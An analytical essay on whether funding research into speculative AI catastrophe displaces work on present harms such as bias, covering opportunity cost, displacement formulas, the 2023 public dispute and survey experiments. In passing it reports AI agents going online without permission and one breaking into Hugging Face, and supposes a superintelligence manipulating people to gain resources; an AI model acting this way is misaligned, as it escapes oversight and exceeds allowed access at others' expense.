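# Opportunity-cost arguments in dividing safety research money between present and speculative hazards

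## Opportunity cost and the dispute over AI safety money

The opportunity cost of spending a resource is the value of the best alternative use given up. Critics of research into the more remote dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use this idea. They argue that money, researchers and public attention are limited, and that whatever is spent on a catastrophe that may never happen can't be spent on the harm AI systems already do. Defenders of the research reply that most of the money would never have gone to present harms, or that the possible losses from a catastrophe are large enough to justify a share of the money anyway.

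For example, someone with a free Saturday could paint her kitchen, work a shift for $150 or visit a friend. If she paints, and the shift was her next best option, painting costs her the price of the paint plus the $150 she didn't earn. The visit doesn't add to the cost, because she could not have worked and visited on the same day.

Research grants work the same way, except that a donor's restrictions can limit which projects compete for the money. Suppose a foundation has $300,000 for a single grant. One team wants to check whether a hiring program rejects older applicants. Another wants to study how engineers could keep control of systems far more capable than today's. If the foundation funds the control study, the opportunity cost is the hiring check. But suppose the donor had restricted the money to control research. The hiring team could then never have received it, so that team loses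 nothing when the foundation funds the control study. The opportunity cost is instead another control project that the foundation could have funded.

A funder also needs to keep marginal value apart from average value. Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or labour; average value is the good done per unit over everything already spent. Here are two invented causes that both prevent injuries:

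| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | $10 million | $2 million |
| Injuries prevented so far | 1,000 | 80 |
| Average per $1 million | 100 | 40 |
| Injuries the next $1 million would prevent | 20 | 35 |

Cause A has a much better average record but is the worse place for the next million, because its staff did the easy, productive work first and what remains is hard. A funder who follows the averages and gives the million to A prevents 20 injuries at an opportunity cost of 35. If V(x) is the benefit from spending x million in total, the average benefit per million is V(x)/x and the marginal benefit of the next million is V(x+1) − V(x). The marginal benefit can also exceed the average, for instance when a laboratory must be built before it can produce any results.

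To decide on a grant, a funder needs to know what the next dollar would do. Biased software has hurt more people than runaway AI has, and extinction would be worse than any bias, but these comparisons don't settle the decision because they are only about the size of a problem.

### Two kinds of hazard and two kinds of work

A documented hazard has already caused recorded harm, so researchers can estimate its frequency from cases. A speculative hazard is one that people infer from models, analogies or arguments, with few or no recorded cases of harm. "Speculative" describes the evidence for a hazard, not its probability. A speculative hazard can gradually become a documented one as cases accumulate.

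The more common labels, "short term" and "long term", fit badly. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures of control over AI systems may cause serious harm within a decade, if they have not already.

The money in dispute pays for two kinds of work. Auditing is the independent examination of an existing AI system or its developer against stated criteria. Long-horizon research is work that its funders expect to produce useful results only after several years, or only if much more capable systems arrive. Auditing often addresses documented hazards and long-horizon research often addresses speculative ones, though not always. Fortune (2022) describes a 2018 study, co-authored by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, that found racial and gender bias in facial recognition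 software. The study tested existing products for a harm that had real victims. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, works on a speculative hazard. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, he told Kaste about roughly ten years of work on alignment, the problem of how people could keep a machine smarter than themselves on their side.

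The other two pairings also exist. Specialists in weapons of mass destruction tried to make GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, do harmful things. This tested an existing system for a catastrophic capability. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly cite the exercise to show that people discover some near-term threats only by watching the newest systems closely. An example of long-horizon research on a documented hazard would be a discrimination study that follows several thousand applicants whom a hiring program rejected, and compares their earnings after ten years with those of similar applicants whom human recruiters judged.

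A funder who moves money from long-horizon research to auditing has therefore not necessarily moved it from speculative hazards to documented ones.

### How the dispute arose

By January 2018, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna had often heard from colleagues and journalists that worry about superintelligence distracted from real, present problems such as algorithmic bias or data privacy. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) asked which resource the two sides were supposed to be competing for, and considered media attention, funding and talent in turn.

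She mostly agreed with the critics about attention. She thought press coverage of advanced AI had been so alarmist that she would have been glad to see the media stop covering superintelligence altogether. She judged the "brain drain" negligible, because the field was tiny and the two problems drew different kinds of people. She denied that they competed for funding. Much of the money for advanced AI safety came from donors with a particular interest in it, such as Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, who were unlikely to fund work unrelated to advanced systems. She described "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She also named problems, such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), where progress would help both sides.

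This argument applies the restricted-grant case to real donors. It's a good argument, but Krakovna gave no figures, and it covers only donors who have already decided what to fund. A government agency or a general science funder can choose between the two kinds of work, so funding one may well leave less money for the other.

The dispute became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who worked on AI's social harms objected that the letter put speculative risks ahead of damage the industry was already doing. In May the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) wrote in a comment for the Oxford Internet Institute, *No need to wait for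 the future*, that experts had been warning of present risks for many years. They ended by calling the focus on imagined long-term risks a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects today.

Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, issued a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave the reply closest to an economist's argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time and attention, and funding has to go to the problems that society ranks highest. They compared the risk from AI to that of a large asteroid strike, which has happened before and could end the species. People still spend little on preventing one, because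 a major effort would take resources from likelier problems such as climate change.

Their conclusion is milder than the argument sounds. They wanted some research on existential risk to continue, and objected only to ranking it as a global priority. This leaves open whether additional funding would be worthwhile, because a cause can rank low overall and still be a good use of the next dollar if it has received hardly any funding. The asteroid comparison alone can't show whether AI was in that position in 2023.

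In June, Nature's editors sided with the critics in *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, for two main reasons. They argued that talk of an all-powerful machine feeds a race between nations, which benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. They added that such talk lets a narrow set of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both complaints are about power and attention, and a funder could accept them without learning how to divide a research budget. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) carried a different objection, that the editors had dismissed the risk without engaging with it.

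Price and Connelly answered in July that it was absurd to assume people can't worry about two things at once, and that *Nature* lacked the expertise to dismiss a danger that many leading scientists in the field took seriously. Writing alone, Price then developed the second point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Anyone who wants to dismiss a catastrophic risk therefore has a much heavier burden of proof than someone who raises it.

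Price conceded that time and money are finite and that someone has to choose, and he saw this as a reason for a coordinated approach that avoids inefficient specialisation. But his rule is about when to take a risk seriously. It justifies spending something on a risk, but a funder can't use it to decide whether the next million should go to preventing catastrophe or to a bias audit. On that question, Price and his opponents mostly don't address each other's arguments. They disagree directly about probability. Price held that the claimed chances of disaster from AI were "very far from tiny", while Richards and colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely.

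By then each camp had a fixed stereotype of the other. Bristow and colleagues, who describe these stereotypes in order to challenge them, list a "resource imbalance" among the AI ethics side's long-standing complaints. The complaint is that existential risk draws funding and talent away from pressing social harms. Some on the alignment side deny that the imbalance exists. The two sides had argued about it for years, but hardly anyone had measured it.

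### The factions in autumn 2026

The current round of the dispute began on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Several leading executives then called for slower development. Over the summer, both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had gone online without permission, and OpenAI's had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. There are now recorded cases of losing control over AI agents, but none of the catastrophe that people fear from it.

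*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, contrasted worry about the far future with alarm over present practical problems, with business and national security as further motives. Three years later, the main dividing line is the pace of AI development. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* puts doomers at one end, accelerationists at the other and a cautious group in between. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR that WVIA also carried, distinguishes more groups. Accelerationists and the "tech right" want development without restrictions. A populist right fears for jobs, children and traditional values. "Safetyists" do research and campaign to prevent catastrophic outcomes, and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to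 do the most good with limited means, supply much of the funding. The AI ethics camp, with Gebru as a notable voice, still holds that society should deal with the harms AI is already causing.

That camp's complaint has persisted even though the subject has changed, and others have taken it up. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, applies it to data centres and weapons. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* focuses on Lavender, a tool that Israeli forces reportedly used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that the more people talk about what AI might decide to do, the less they talk about what its makers are choosing to do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*) thinks the constant focus on the end of the world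 has made matters worse.

In one recent version of the argument, one speculative hazard crowds out another. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers spent much of their careers on climate and nuclear controversies, says that fear of extinction has "diverted time and attention" from the ways people might misuse AI. Much of what it considers neglected is itself catastrophic and has yet to happen, such as an AI-enabled nuclear war that leaves survivors.

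The fullest recent rebuttal, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, deals with motive. Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and academics with no stake share the fear. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similar permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't address whether they displace attention from present harms, because sincere warnings take up as much news coverage as cynical ones. Survey experiments can test whether readers who worry about extinction come to care less about bias.

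Politicians have begun to combine the two concerns. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports that voters in the November midterm elections backed new restrictions on data centres or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 state and local questions with complete counts. It also reports that the new members who favour a pause in AI development tend to come from the progressive wing. But voting costs no money, and a coalition that agrees on a ballot question may still disagree about how to divide a budget.

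### Why older fields help

Nobody can yet tell which AI hazards funders have neglected, but people working on nuclear safety, drug safety and climate policy have had decades to find out what was neglected in their fields. Nuclear engineers had to decide which accidents were credible when they had little experience of any, and later accidents tested their choices. Governments have paid both to trace the harm from medicines already on sale and to prepare for biological attacks that might never come. Rich countries promised climate money on top of their existing aid, and economists can check the accounts to see whether they provided it.

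The Space Shuttle, which Price uses as a warning, illustrates how a long record can help settle a disagreement about risk, but AI has no such record for its worst hazards. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before the programme ended in 2011.

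However, hindsight is also biased, and will tend to make successful precaution in these fields look like waste. Accidents that happened appear in the historical record, but an accident that good research prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen.

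## The argument, premise by premise

Critics usually give the opportunity-cost argument in a sentence or two and leave some of the steps unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Work on the speculative hazard and work on the documented one draw on the same limited resource.
2. Spending on the speculative hazard reduces work on the documented one.
3. Someone could move the resource back, and it would then go to the documented hazard.
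4. It would do more good there.

The conclusion is that someone should move it.

The resource can be money, skilled people or public attention, but it has to be the same one throughout the argument. Even if stories about extinction push stories about biased software off the front page, it doesn't follow that a foundation should move a grant, because editors, not foundations, decide what goes on the front page.

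The argument depends on the two kinds of work sharing a limited resource. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy more or less deny that they do. They see "a false appearance of scarcity" in the debate, and think that building safe machines would also help with many of the problems that sceptics want to put first. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, compares the situation to medicine, where scientists study many diseases at once. But a medical research council with a fixed budget does take money from one disease when it gives more to another. Anyone dividing a fixed sum between present and speculative hazards faces the same scarcity, however much the two projects have in common.

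Two causes can also share a limited resource without one gaining at the other's expense, because the loss may fall on some third use. In that case premise 2 is false. The Astral Codex Ten essay *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* gives the example of Republican obstruction in Congress and new COVID variants in poor countries. Both subjects take up newspaper columns, but nobody tells people to stop worrying about one for the sake of the other.

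Premise 3 is about where the money would go next. The essay's guess is that if the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, stopped paying for long-term AI research, it would probably turn to nuclear war, pandemics or other existential risks, and that Elon Musk would spend the money on another project of his own. If so, a critic who talked either donor out of funding long-term AI research would hurt that research without helping work on present hazards. The critic could still argue that the original grants did damage if they drew staff away from present work, but withdrawing the grants wouldn't repair it.

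If premise 4 is false, the money can be moved but does less good in its new use. Richards and colleagues come close to the right question when they ask whether extra funding for, say, AI's current effect on labour matters less than work on existential risk. "Extra" makes this a question about marginal value, but they don't answer it. They say only that opinions vary and that calculations with infinite losses aren't a convincing way to decide.

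### The test in one formula

Let m_S be the marginal value of speculative work and m_P the marginal value of present work, meaning work on documented hazards. The displacement rate, d, is the amount by which present work shrinks for each dollar given to the speculative hazard. The net good of that dollar is

m_S − d × m_P

Suppose a dollar spent on speculative hazards does 2 units of good (m_S = 2) and a dollar spent on present hazards does 3 (m_P = 3), in whatever unit the funder prefers. These numbers are made up, and m_S in particular is very hard to estimate. If each dollar for speculative work displaces 20 cents of present work, the net good is 2 − 0.2 × 3 = +1.4. If it displaces a full dollar, the net is 2 − 3 = −1. The net is zero when the displaced fraction, d, is 2/3.

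Premise 4 is true throughout this example, since a dollar always does more good in present work, but the speculative spending is still worthwhile at d = 0.2. So a critic who shows only that present work does more good per dollar hasn't shown that money for speculative work does any harm. Defenders also need more than low displacement, because if m_S were 0.1, the net at d = 0.2 would be −0.5.

The same threshold applies to withdrawing money from speculative work. Each dollar withdrawn loses 2 units of value, and each dollar that reaches present work gains 3, so the move is worthwhile only if more than 67 cents of each withdrawn dollar gets there. That share need not equal d. A ministry might fund a research institute entirely by cutting its auditing budget, then close the institute ten years later and return the money to the treasury, so that none of it goes back to auditing.

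The formula also leaves out uses of the money other than present AI work. If a fund takes a dollar from pandemic prevention and gives it to AI control research, d may be 0, but pandemic prevention has still lost a dollar. That is an ordinary opportunity cost, though not the one these critics object to.

The value of d depends on how much the whole pool grows when speculative work receives money. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) imagines two neighbouring fields inside a larger one. If the larger field's pool is fixed, whatever one gains the other loses. But attention to one may make people care more about the larger field, and the pool may then grow enough that the other gains too. Let g be the growth of the whole pool for each dollar that speculative work receives. Present work has to supply whatever part of the dollar that growth doesn't cover,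 so d = 1 − g.

| Case | g | d | Net good of a dollar (m_S = 2, m_P = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder divides a fixed budget between the two | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A third of the money is new | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Most of the money is new | 0.8 | 0.2 | +1.4 |
| All of the money is new | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| The spending draws further money into present work | 1.3 | −0.3 | +2.9 |

When a funder divides a fixed budget, d = 1 by arithmetic. If an agency has $10 million for two programmes and gives one $6 million, it has $4 million left for the other, and each further dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. Outside donors might fill the gap, which would lower d for the field as a whole, but the agency can't count on them.

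New money can have a d near 0 because nobody would have spent it on AI's present harms anyway. It may not be exactly 0. If a new donor offers high salaries and hires away people who audit AI systems, auditing shrinks even though its budget hasn't changed. Economists have tried to measure displacement in climate aid, where governments keep accounts of what they gave before and after.

Displacement is negative when spending on one kind of work brings in support for the other. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates this with police brutality and police fabrication of evidence. Publicity about either one persuades people that the police commit abuses, so a campaigner against one has reason to welcome campaigns against the other. The essay suggests that closely related subjects are likely to be either complements or substitutes, and it's hard to tell which. It mocks the idea that near-term and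 long-term AI risk are the only two substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe", but it does mention one other case, an article arguing that money for research into cures for disabling conditions should go to social support for disabled people instead. That article assumed a funder with a single budget for disability, so d was 1 and the opportunity-cost argument made sense.

Two kinds of work can also make each other more useful without attracting any money. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can magnify other existential risks. Müller and Spielkamp sketch one way this could happen in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. In their account, rights violations erode democracy, and weakened democracies fail to coordinate and so can't deal with existential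 threats.

Links like these raise m_P in the formula, because present work then also does some good against catastrophe. If m_P rises from 3 to 4, the break-even d falls from 0.67 to 0.5. This strengthens the critics' case, although people often cite such links to show that the two camps needn't quarrel. Work on speculative hazards can also help with present ones, which raises m_S. Richards and colleagues concede some of these benefits, such as the immediate use of research on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems. The value of d itself changes only if funders respond to the links by giving more.

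### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give a different reconstruction, the most careful one published, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They based it on what critics had said in the media and called it the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that public talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, and leads executives to dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and politicians to write bills about future systems. The second premise is that, if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from real harms that AI causes today.

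They reject most of this. Investment did rise, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, almost eight times the 2022 figure. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They accept that executives are prominent, but attribute this to the power and money executives already had. They find limited evidence on corporate framing, and cite a news report that Google's chief executive told employees that biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model were "unacceptable". Their example for politicians is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

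They also doubt the second premise, because attention and resources "are not always zero-sum". They concede that the talk could cause some distraction. For example, someone worried about present harm might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective. Overall, they conclude that the argument lacks empirical support. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That is a reason to check their examples, which are rather thin. Newsom's veto was one governor's decision about one bill, and it doesn't show how many hours legislators spent on that bill that they might have spent on another.

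Most of these objections don't apply to the budget version of the argument. If a foundation turns down an auditing project to pay for control research, it makes no difference to the auditors whether ChatGPT or the fear of extinction caused the investment boom, or whether executives talk too much.

The zero-sum objection does apply here, because it amounts to saying that d is below 1. It is a good reply to a critic who treats all AI money as a single pool, but it doesn't help a funder with a fixed budget, who can give more to one area only by giving less to another. The concession about training data also applies to the fixed-budget version of the argument, since it describes two measures that compete for the same engineers.

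Swoboda and colleagues also argue that concern for present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This is evidence against a large displacement, but growth alone doesn't show that d is 0. Suppose speculative work gains $10 million while auditing rises from $10 million to $15 million. If auditing would otherwise have reached $18 million, it has lost $3 million, and d is 0.3.

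The Distraction Argument has no counterpart to premises 3 and 4. It concludes that talk about speculative hazards distracts people, but a funder who accepted that would still need to know whether money could be moved and what effect that would have. So neither proving nor refuting the Distraction Argument would settle whether the budget version is correct.

### Three arguments to keep apart from it

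Some critics' main objection is that the speculative hazard isn't real. Häggström quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk from AI a "ghost story", and he agrees that if she's right there is a strong case for redirecting the money. In the formula, her view means that m_S is at or near 0. The spending is then harmful if the displacement d is positive, and merely wasted if d = 0.

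Even if a funder does not believe in the speculative hazard, it does not follow that the money should go to AI audits. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which disputes the leading arguments for the hazard, notes that such doubts may make work on poverty, global health or climate change more attractive.

The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that this disbelief explains why the opportunity-cost complaint is so common in AI. Campaigners seldom attack another cause's funding unless they think that cause is worthless, in which case cutting it appears to lose nothing of value. A critic who reasons this way has assumed premise 4 without arguing for it.

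Another argument is that companies use the speculative hazard to avoid regulation. Müller and Spielkamp write that AI companies can look responsible by doing safety research while escaping accountability for more immediate harms. If so, the damage comes from weaker laws, and it could happen even if safety research took no money from auditing. A funder could count this as a separate harm of speculative work. But the argument is weak against a donor who has no ties to the industry and whose grants no company can use to look responsible.

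The remaining argument is that the wrong people set the priorities. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. Müller and Spielkamp object to influence gained through money. They report that a fellowship run by the funder Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

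The complaint about who decides is separate from opportunity cost. If a randomly chosen panel of citizens had divided the money exactly as the present funders do, that complaint would largely disappear, but auditing would have lost just as much.

### The argument turned round

The four premises also allow a defender of long-horizon research to make the reverse accusation, that present work displaces preparation. The net good of a dollar for present work is then m_P − e × m_S, where e is the amount by which speculative work shrinks for each dollar given to present work. With the earlier numbers the accusation fails even at e = 1, because the net good is 3 − 2 = +1. If m_S were 12, it would succeed at any e above 0.25. The defender also has to show that present work drew money from long-horizon research and that the money would go back there, which is as hard as showing the same for the original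 accusation.

Few AI safety advocates complain that work on present harms takes money from theirs. Häggström, whose own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, expected to find both camps telling each other to step aside, but such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. The nearest equivalents from the safety side were an occasional snide remark and comparisons that ranked the risks. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, for example, called being overtaken by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias, but added that bias needs urgent action now. Perhaps advocates with their own donors don't feel that auditing costs them much.

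Müller and Spielkamp fear an extreme version, arguing that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people, so no present concern can compete. Richards and colleagues make a similar point by comparison with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. If m_S were infinite, present work would be unjustified if it displaced any speculative work, and speculative work could never be faulted for displacing present work. This is a fair objection to anyone who calculates that way, but a defender doesn't have to. Häggström accepts the longtermist argument but would rather tell the public that they and their families could die within years. Those deaths would be an enormous but finite loss, so the probability of catastrophe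 and the rate of displacement would both matter again.

The more practical case for the reversed argument is about lead time, the gap between paying for research and being able to use the results. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy warn that safety methods may take longer to develop than superintelligence itself, and compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside cite a report for the US Department of Defense that found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. It's unclear how well that figure applies to AI, because nobody knows whether today's models are an early stage of the dangerous system or a different kind of system.

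Richards and colleagues expect plenty of warning before an AI could do without people, because it would first need automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and people could intervene at each step towards them. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might get what it needed by manipulating people, and that developers may not recognise a dangerous capability before they have built it. A funder can safely pay for audits first only if the warning would leave enough time to do the research on the speculative hazard. If that research takes ten years and the warning comes five years ahead, research funded only after the warning would finish five years too late.

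## Whether worry about distant catastrophe crowds out concern for present harm

Premise 1 of the opportunity-cost argument is that speculative and documented hazards draw on the same limited resource. This is true by definition for a fixed budget but less clear for attention, because someone who starts to worry about one danger needn't stop worrying about another. Ethicists and psychologists debated this question over nanotechnology and climate change years before critics of AI safety took it up.

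### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

In the mid-2000s, ethicists debated whether nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, would one day make people immortal or join their minds to machines. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected that ethicists have limited concern to give and shouldn't waste it on "incredible futures" while current developments need it. *Against nanoethics* describes this as the opportunity cost of worrying about something that may never happen.

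Nordmann blamed a faulty step in reasoning that he called "if and then". A writer might start by saying that if researchers could ever conquer ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. By the end of the argument, the writer has dropped the "if" and treats anyone who doubts the research today as an accomplice to murder.

One of Nordmann's examples was a device that lets paralysed patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. It managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits four years later, and the draft minutes of a workshop projected that at this rate it might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann denied there was any such trend, because steering a device by concentrating isn't an early stage of transmitting thoughts. Doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, which changes a patient's movement and mood at the flick of a switch,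 and he thought ethicists should be looking at that.

Nordmann also counted human-level AI among his incredible futures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without it is making a big assumption. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to prepare for it, which is nearly the opposite of the rule Price later proposed for catastrophic risks. But Nordmann didn't object to concern about distant hazards as such. He approved of how people had handled global warming, because they first checked that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. AI would do better on that test now than in 2007, since there are recorded cases of agents escaping their developers' control.

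Defenders of speculative ethics reply that if ethicists discussed only what was already happening or likely, scientists would have no guidance about where their work should lead. They add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours preparing even for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. They accept that ethicists' time is limited, but think it should go wherever further work would do the most good, whether or not the topic is speculative.

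Hansson argues in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that unrealistic examples can do harm in applied ethics by diverting attention from urgent problems. Hansson accepts that such examples can be justified in basic moral philosophy, provided the principles being tested are meant to hold in extreme cases.

Speculation can also direct attention towards the present. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, discuss writing on artificial placentas, which can't yet replace pregnancy. One scholar imagines a world in which white women choose whether to use the device and black women are coerced into it, to show how unequal maternity care already is. In that case, thinking about the future technology complements work on the present harm. Nordmann's examples support the opposite view, but neither set is evidence of how often ethicists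 who take up a speculative subject drop a current one.

### Worry and attention

Psychologists have a more general version of Nordmann's claim. The psychologist Elke Weber coined the phrase "finite pool of worry" in 2006 for the hypothesis that people can handle only so many bad things at a time, so when concern about one issue rises, concern about another should fall. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, published that year, she warned climate campaigners to raise concern carefully, because people might become less concerned about other risks. Her main subject was why global warming frightened people so little. She argued that worry drives decisions about risk, and that recent personal experience strongly influences how people judge a risk.

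*There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* describes how the theory has changed in recent years to put more emphasis on attention as the limited resource. A person's attention to a hazard can fall while her worry about it stays the same. During a pandemic, someone might spend every evening watching reports from hospitals and read nothing about floods for months, but still tell a pollster that she is as worried about floods as she was the year before.

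The difference between worry and attention affects what counts as evidence about AI. Survey ratings measure worry, while searches, newspaper coverage and legislative time measure attention. If only attention is finite, extinction warnings could displace front-page stories about AI bias without making readers any less worried about it.

### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on worry directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

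Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that any difference between groups would come from the content.

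Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened.

The existential headlines did raise concern about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they increased AI's perceived capability of causing such outcomes by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If they also distracted people, they should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. These are the effects on those ratings:

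| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a result with a value below 0.05 as hard to attribute to chance. Only the first row has a value below 0.05, and in that row the existential headlines made people more concerned about immediate harms.

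The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the threshold. People who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as the critics would predict. Study 3 didn't reproduce this result. It was larger and had every participant rate every statement, whereas Study 2 gave each person one statement of each kind. Calculated from the unadjusted P value, the 95% interval for impact in Study 3 runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, but a small one doesn't. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Half of Study 2's participants were British and none of Study 3's were, so people in the two countries may also have reacted differently.

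*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than the data allow. It treats the result as close to definitive and claims it shows that warnings about extinction clearly increase concern about immediate harms. One of the seven estimates supports that, and it became much weaker when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

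The ratings also don't measure what people would give up. A participant can rate both hazards 8 out of 10, whereas a funder with a fixed budget must spend less on one to spend more on the other. The surveys included some questions that come closer to a choice, such as ranking the risks and signing a petition, but the article tests the distraction hypothesis on the three ratings alone. It also measures opinion after one reading of five headlines. Years of coverage could have a different effect, in either direction.

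Newsrooms and legislatures can behave differently from individual survey participants. If a committee spent its only AI hearing of the year on extinction, it would have no hearing left for biased hiring software, even if voters were as worried about that software as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

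### What happened after spring 2023

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote one of the critical essays of 2023, has since said he was wrong about distraction. In the statement quoted in the LessWrong post, he distinguishes the effect on individual opinion from the effect on the coalitions that lobby over policy, and thinks the feared distraction has not occurred in either. He cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as an early case of the AI safety and AI ethics camps benefiting from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

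The order came about five months after the extinction statement, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress spent the second half of that year introducing bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and similar subjects. Both would be hard to explain if talk of extinction had taken over policymaking. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the critics. Of its four roundtables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that present harms were better handled through existing international and national processes. That may be right, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions, so each one on catastrophe left one fewer for other subjects.

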